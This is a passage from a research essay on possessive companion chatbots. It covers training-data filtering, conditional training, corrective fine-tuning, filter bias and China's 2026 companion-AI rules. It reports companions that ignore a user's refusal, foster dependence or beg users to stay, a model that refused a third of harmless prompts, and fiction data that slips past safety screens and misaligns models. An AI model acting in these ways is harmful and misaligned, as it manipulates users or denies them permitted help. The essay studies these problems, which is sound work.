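| She chose a character with a clear description | Roughly what the description says |
| She chose a character whose definition was hidden | Only what she could see |
| She asked for a friend, a brother or a neutral assistant | No possessiveness at all |

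A user who agreed to Luca's jealousy and enjoyed it for an hour may later want it to stop. A companion that treats her objection as part of the drama can't reliably tell a character's "no" from a user's, and a model that has learned from dark romance may continue the scene. Human role-players can deal with this problem by agreeing on a way to speak out of character. A company could build the same thing into its app, as a button that ends the scene and that the model cannot interpret as dialogue.

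A scene can be harmful even when the user consents to it, as Ayrin found with Amanda. A user might also keep asking for a controlling partner because she has come to think she deserves one. But an unrequested scene removes choice, warning and the sense of authorship all at once, and defenders of both dark romance and role-play rely on these protections. Researchers who study harm to users should therefore record who asked for the behavior and whether it stopped on request.

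### Comparing the same script read and enacted

None of the studies described here had some people read an abusive script and others act out the same script in a chat. The virtual reality research compares viewpoints on partner abuse, and Shih's experiment has people enact a conflict, but neither includes a group of readers.

Researchers could make the comparison by matching participants in threes. One person would chat with a companion that objects to her party, asks who will be there and sulks when she refuses. The second would read that conversation as a transcript, and the third would read it as a scene in a novel, changed as little as possible. All three would encounter the same lines and ending, so any difference between the people who chatted and those who read the transcript would come from having taken part.

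A few weeks later, the researchers would ask each participant how she would respond if a real partner told her what to wear. The study would need about 390 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation. Half of each group could choose the possessive character from a menu with a clear warning, while the other half would meet him without choosing him or being warned. Participants must be able to stop at any time, and the researchers would have to count those who did, since the people most upset by Luca would be the most likely to leave.

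## Whether changing the training data changes the behavior

If companion chatbots learn possessiveness from romance fiction, a model trained without the possessive scenes should be less possessive. Removing the scenes would test this and might also reduce the behavior. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used this kind of test to study emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior spreads from one subject to others. They estimated how much each harmful training example contributed to the misalignment, filtered the examples by those estimates, and retrained the models. The misalignment became substantially stronger or weaker depending on what they removed, which is good evidence that those examples helped cause it.

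No published experiment seems to have tested whether changing the romance fiction in a chatbot's training data changes its behavior. The closest experiments use more generally harmful text, such as insults or dangerous instructions, but developers could apply the same methods to scenes with possessive characters.

| Method | What the developer does with a scene in which a lover ignores a refusal | What fewer possessive replies would show |
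|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Deletes it before training | The model had been learning possessiveness from such scenes |
| Conditional training | Keeps it with a label, then asks for unlabeled text when people use the model | The model can separate such scenes from other text |
| Corrective fine-tuning | Leaves it in, then adds examples of a partner who accepts a refusal | Little about the source, because the examples could suppress jealousy learned from anything |

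### Filtering

Filtering works well for facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used it to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon:

1. A language model extracted key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject.
2. A program searched the training data for these terms. About 92 percent of the documents had too few of them to need any further check.
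3. The strict version of the filter deleted all the remaining documents. In a lighter version, a small classifier read the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones.
4. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data, and another on all of it.

The strict filter removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse on the dangerous biology and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. They still resisted learning the material when the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of it.

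A filter can also delete part of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine. This reduced medical ability as much as deleting entire documents did, with less damage to other abilities. The method worked better in larger models. It could be used to remove a threat from a novel and keep the rest of the chapter.

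O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a few documents and fails for general tendencies such as toxicity. Possessiveness is a way of behaving rather than a set of facts. A model can't name a virus's mutations without having learned them, but it can write "Stay home with me tonight" using common words.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then gave the models safety training and fine-tuned them on school math problems to see whether the safety training would last. After this, the model trained on unselected text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, and the one trained on only the safest text complied with 43.8 percent. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen unsafe text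 fails to learn how to respond to it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a similar effect by adding text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of 4chan text, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from one of their two tests.

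| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of the model's internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The first row supports the claim that training on toxic text makes a model behave worse. The other rows are evidence against removing all of that text, because every treatment worked better on the model trained on some of it. Li and colleagues found that this model had a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which probably made toxic behavior easier to target. The 4chan text hardly affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. When 4chan text made up more than 10 percent of the training data, the benefit for steering shrank.

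If possessiveness works the same way, the value of filtering depends on how a company trains the model afterward. Removing possessive scenes might produce a gentler companion if the company deploys a base model with little further training, as Chai did with lit-6B, but it might also make careful later training less effective. A test of whether these scenes cause possessive behavior should therefore compare base models as well as finished chatbots, because later training might hide a real effect.

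The effect would also depend on how precisely the filter selects scenes. In the earlier invented example with two genres, deleting half of all romance would reduce the share of possessive replies in a companion scene from 24 percent to about 20 percent. Deleting half of the possessive replies and nothing else would reduce it to about 14 percent.

Filtering the training data also cannot control what users put in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt contained the information. Similarly, a user-written greeting in which a mafia boss has just locked the door gives the model some of the kind of material that a filter removed.

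Most companies that build companion chatbots on another firm's model cannot filter that model's pretraining data. *Position* (2026), a paper warning that censors could misuse alignment methods, notes that only well-resourced organizations can change pretraining data and retrain a model from scratch. A smaller company can still filter the role-play logs it uses for fine-tuning.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested this kind of filtering on UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers used a language model to predict which conversations would cause misalignment, then removed them before fine-tuning. Of the methods they compared, this one increased misalignment the least in all four models, though a simpler filter tied with it in one. Deleting half of the data at random was worse than deleting nothing in at least one comparison, so the benefit did not come simply from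 training on less data.

Possessiveness may be harder to filter because it takes many forms, such as sulking in one log and a rule about clothes in another. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added unwanted traits to training data and then tried to stop models from learning them. Token filtering was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits than the other methods they tried. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data made up mostly of fiction and role-play can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

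### Conditional training

AO3's writers tag their stories so that readers can choose or avoid them, and conditional training gives a model similar information. For possessive romance, it could work as follows:

1. People or a classifier mark the passages in which control passes as love.
2. The developer trains the model on all the text, with a label next to each marked passage.
3. When someone uses the model, the software asks for unlabeled text or rejects drafts that are likely to lead to the label.

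Li and colleagues compared their approach with an older version of this method, which begins each training text with a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. When they asked a model trained this way for a non-toxic post, it scored 19.0 on the test in the table, compared with 41.4 for the ordinary model. On a second test, with prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, it scored 30.1, barely below the ordinary model's 31.2. It was also slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

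Maini and colleagues had more success with a warning token, which they inserted at 5 percent of the positions in unsafe passages. As the model writes, their program checks how likely each possible continuation is to produce the warning next and discards the riskier half. Other changes to the data alone resulted in a 20 percent rate of compliance with harmful requests, and adding the warnings lowered it to about 8 percent. When the researchers used the warnings only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30 percent. A company that adds the warnings by fine-tuning a finished model might therefore benefit much less.

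The safer models did about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests of ability, and Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests. But Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested the published model and found that it refused 33 percent of harmless prompts, about twice the rate of their own models. A companion that refuses so often would frustrate someone who wants to write a scene with a villain.

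Minder and colleagues used comments instead of labels. A language model wrote short first-person reflections based on a list of principles, and the researchers inserted them into about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. In a romance, a comment after "You're not going out like that" might be "I wouldn't speak to a partner this way."

The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Models that saw the comments throughout pretraining chose the harmful option in moral dilemmas 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model did. A filtered model, made for comparison, was not trained to predict the most harmful documents, which made up 5.5 percent of the tokens. Like the ordinary model, it ranked learning and creativity above truthfulness and justice.

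Comments added only near the end of pretraining made the models harder to trick into answering harmful requests but did not improve their choices in the dilemmas. This differs from what Tice and colleagues found, so it is unclear whether a romance experiment could save money by starting at that stage.

For companion apps, labeling abusive passages in the training data has an advantage over deleting them, because the model can still play a possessive man when a user wants one. The company could allow the labeled kind of text only for characters described as possessive, which would still protect someone who had asked for a brother or a study partner. The label would have to outweigh other cues, though, such as the name "CEO" on a character whose description doesn't mention jealousy.

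Labels could also make the causal test cheaper, since researchers could ask one model for both kinds of text and compare its behavior. The label would need to be a meaningless symbol, because a model told to avoid "controlling partners" might rely on what it already knows about those words. A similar effect appeared in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), in which researchers trained a model with each page's web address attached. Starting the model's output with Wikipedia's address made the output less toxic, but the address also reduced toxicity, to a lesser degree, in a model trained without addresses.

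### Corrective fine-tuning

Corrective fine-tuning trains a model on the moments when an abusive script usually begins. Writers could collect messages in which a user mentions friends, turns down a kiss or ends the relationship. For each one, they would write a reply that stays in character without punishing the user. For example, a brooding vampire could tell a user who is going to a party with friends to enjoy it, and ask to hear about it tomorrow. Some examples would have to continue for many turns, because a character can apologize for pressuring the user and then start again.

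*INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark for companion behavior, could help measure whether a change in training data changes how a chatbot behaves. Its categories include replies that present the chatbot as better than human company, replies meant to keep the user engaged, and replies that encourage the user to talk to another person.

Maini and colleagues reduced a model's compliance with harmful requests by using corrective text, although they added it during pretraining. Replacing moderately unsafe text with versions that explained its dangers, while keeping the safest text, reduced compliance from 38.8 to 33.6 percent. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refused a request and explained why reduced it to 25.1 percent, and adding moral lessons reduced it to 20.0 percent. By analogy, it might help to train a companion chatbot on scenes in which a character realizes that his jealousy is hurting someone,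 as well as on polite replies about parties.

A few corrective examples may be enough to change behavior in the situations they cover. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in their fine-tuning data from 0 to 60 percent. The models' resistance to harmful requests improved sharply at first and only modestly beyond 5 percent. Their choices in the moral dilemmas, which the examples did not cover, hardly changed. Similarly, a companion chatbot that learns to approve of the user going to parties might still object when the user takes a job in another city.

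Further training can also undo the improvement. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 examples about chemistry. Compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples brought it back to about 2 percent. A company that regularly trains on new role-play logs should therefore include its corrective examples every time.

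The closest work to companions is the study of role-play fine-tuning by Zhao and colleagues. Their safer method scores each training example for its effect on both role-play and safety, so a developer can assess a character's examples individually instead of keeping or deleting the whole character. Zhao and colleagues did not measure respect for a partner's wishes, but a similar score for it could identify the lines that train a character to ignore a refusal.

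### What filters remove by mistake

Existing filters mostly look for sexual or abusive language, which doesn't reliably identify abusive scripts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing "not safe for work" content from all of the Beam language model's pretraining data. Such a filter misses stalker heroes in stories without explicit scenes, and it can delete a sex scene between two enthusiastic partners.

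Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four pretraining filters on sentences from Common Crawl, including a blocklist of sexual words that developers have used to clean well-known datasets. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the blocklist caught 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. It caught 61.4 percent of those mentioning women and 47.3 percent of those mentioning men. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) also found that filters based on rules or classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

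Neither study measured how much fiction filtering removes. But a filter like this would probably remove a good deal of queer romance, because it often names its characters' identities and includes sex. Much of that writing is on AO3 and may include some of the most careful scenes about consent.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that the filters flagged, some of them because they were first-person testimony. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not a general error rate.

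Survivors' stories are especially hard to tell apart from dark romance because they contain the same threats. A woman's account of leaving her husband may quote him saying "You're mine," and a classifier that processes only that passage doesn't have the next chapter, in which she leaves him. Even a fairly accurate filter would wrongly remove many passages. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 romance passages present control as love, and a classifier catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. It would remove 40 passages correctly and 95 by mistake.

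A model trained without examples of controlling behavior may also fail to recognize it. Li and colleagues found that models became better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan posts in their training data increased. If a user tells her companion that her husband reads her messages, the companion should recognize the danger, but one trained only on gentle romances might interpret his behavior as attentive. Keeping advice columns and survivors' accounts in the training data would reduce this risk, but only if the filter could distinguish them from the stories it was supposed to remove.

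### Rules on companion training data

China has rules specifically for the data used to train companion chatbots. Five government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on April 10, 2026, and the measures took effect on July 15 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). The measures cover services for the Chinese public that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction.

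Article 11 covers both pretraining and fine-tuning. According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), an English summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, training data must have lawful sources and comply with "laws, administrative regulations, and socialist core values." Companies must clean and label the data, make it more diverse, inspect it routinely and assess the safety of any synthetic data. They must also make the model's output safer with methods such as negative sampling, which generally means training with examples of what to avoid.

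Article 11 does not mention romance, jealousy or control. A company that trained on pirated novels might violate its requirement for lawful sources even if every hero was kind, while one that licensed stories about domineering chief executives might comply, unless regulators decided that such heroes conflict with socialist core values. According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), an earlier draft also called for datasets that embody "excellent traditional Chinese culture," a requirement that the final version omits.

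In Chinese regulation, "safe" training data can mean something quite different from data without abusive scripts. China finalized a general standard for generative models' training data in April 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes in its introduction to a translation of the draft, *Cybersecurity Technology*, that safety under the standard includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

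The measures also affect role-play logs. Under Article 16, companies need a user's separate consent to train on chats that contain sensitive personal information, unless another law provides otherwise. This could stop one user's intimate conversations from shaping another user's companion. But the rule protects privacy rather than the quality of the relationship, so a company could still train on a jealous conversation if the user agreed.

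Companies must submit a safety assessment before launching a companion service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how they process training data. If no other law sets a penalty, serious violations can lead to suspension of the service and fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. For a large company, the fines would probably matter much less than a suspension.

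Other articles regulate only disclosure or access. Article 18 requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors. A company could obey both without changing its model, and its companion would be just as possessive with adults.

The measures also restrict some of the behavior itself. The full text, available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), prohibits pandering to users in ways that create emotional dependence and damage their real relationships. It also requires a service to stop when the user asks to leave, and bans prolonging the conversation to keep them from leaving. A regulator could enforce that rule against a companion that begs its user to stay, and wouldn't need to find out whether the companion learned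 this from a novel, a role-play log or engagement training.
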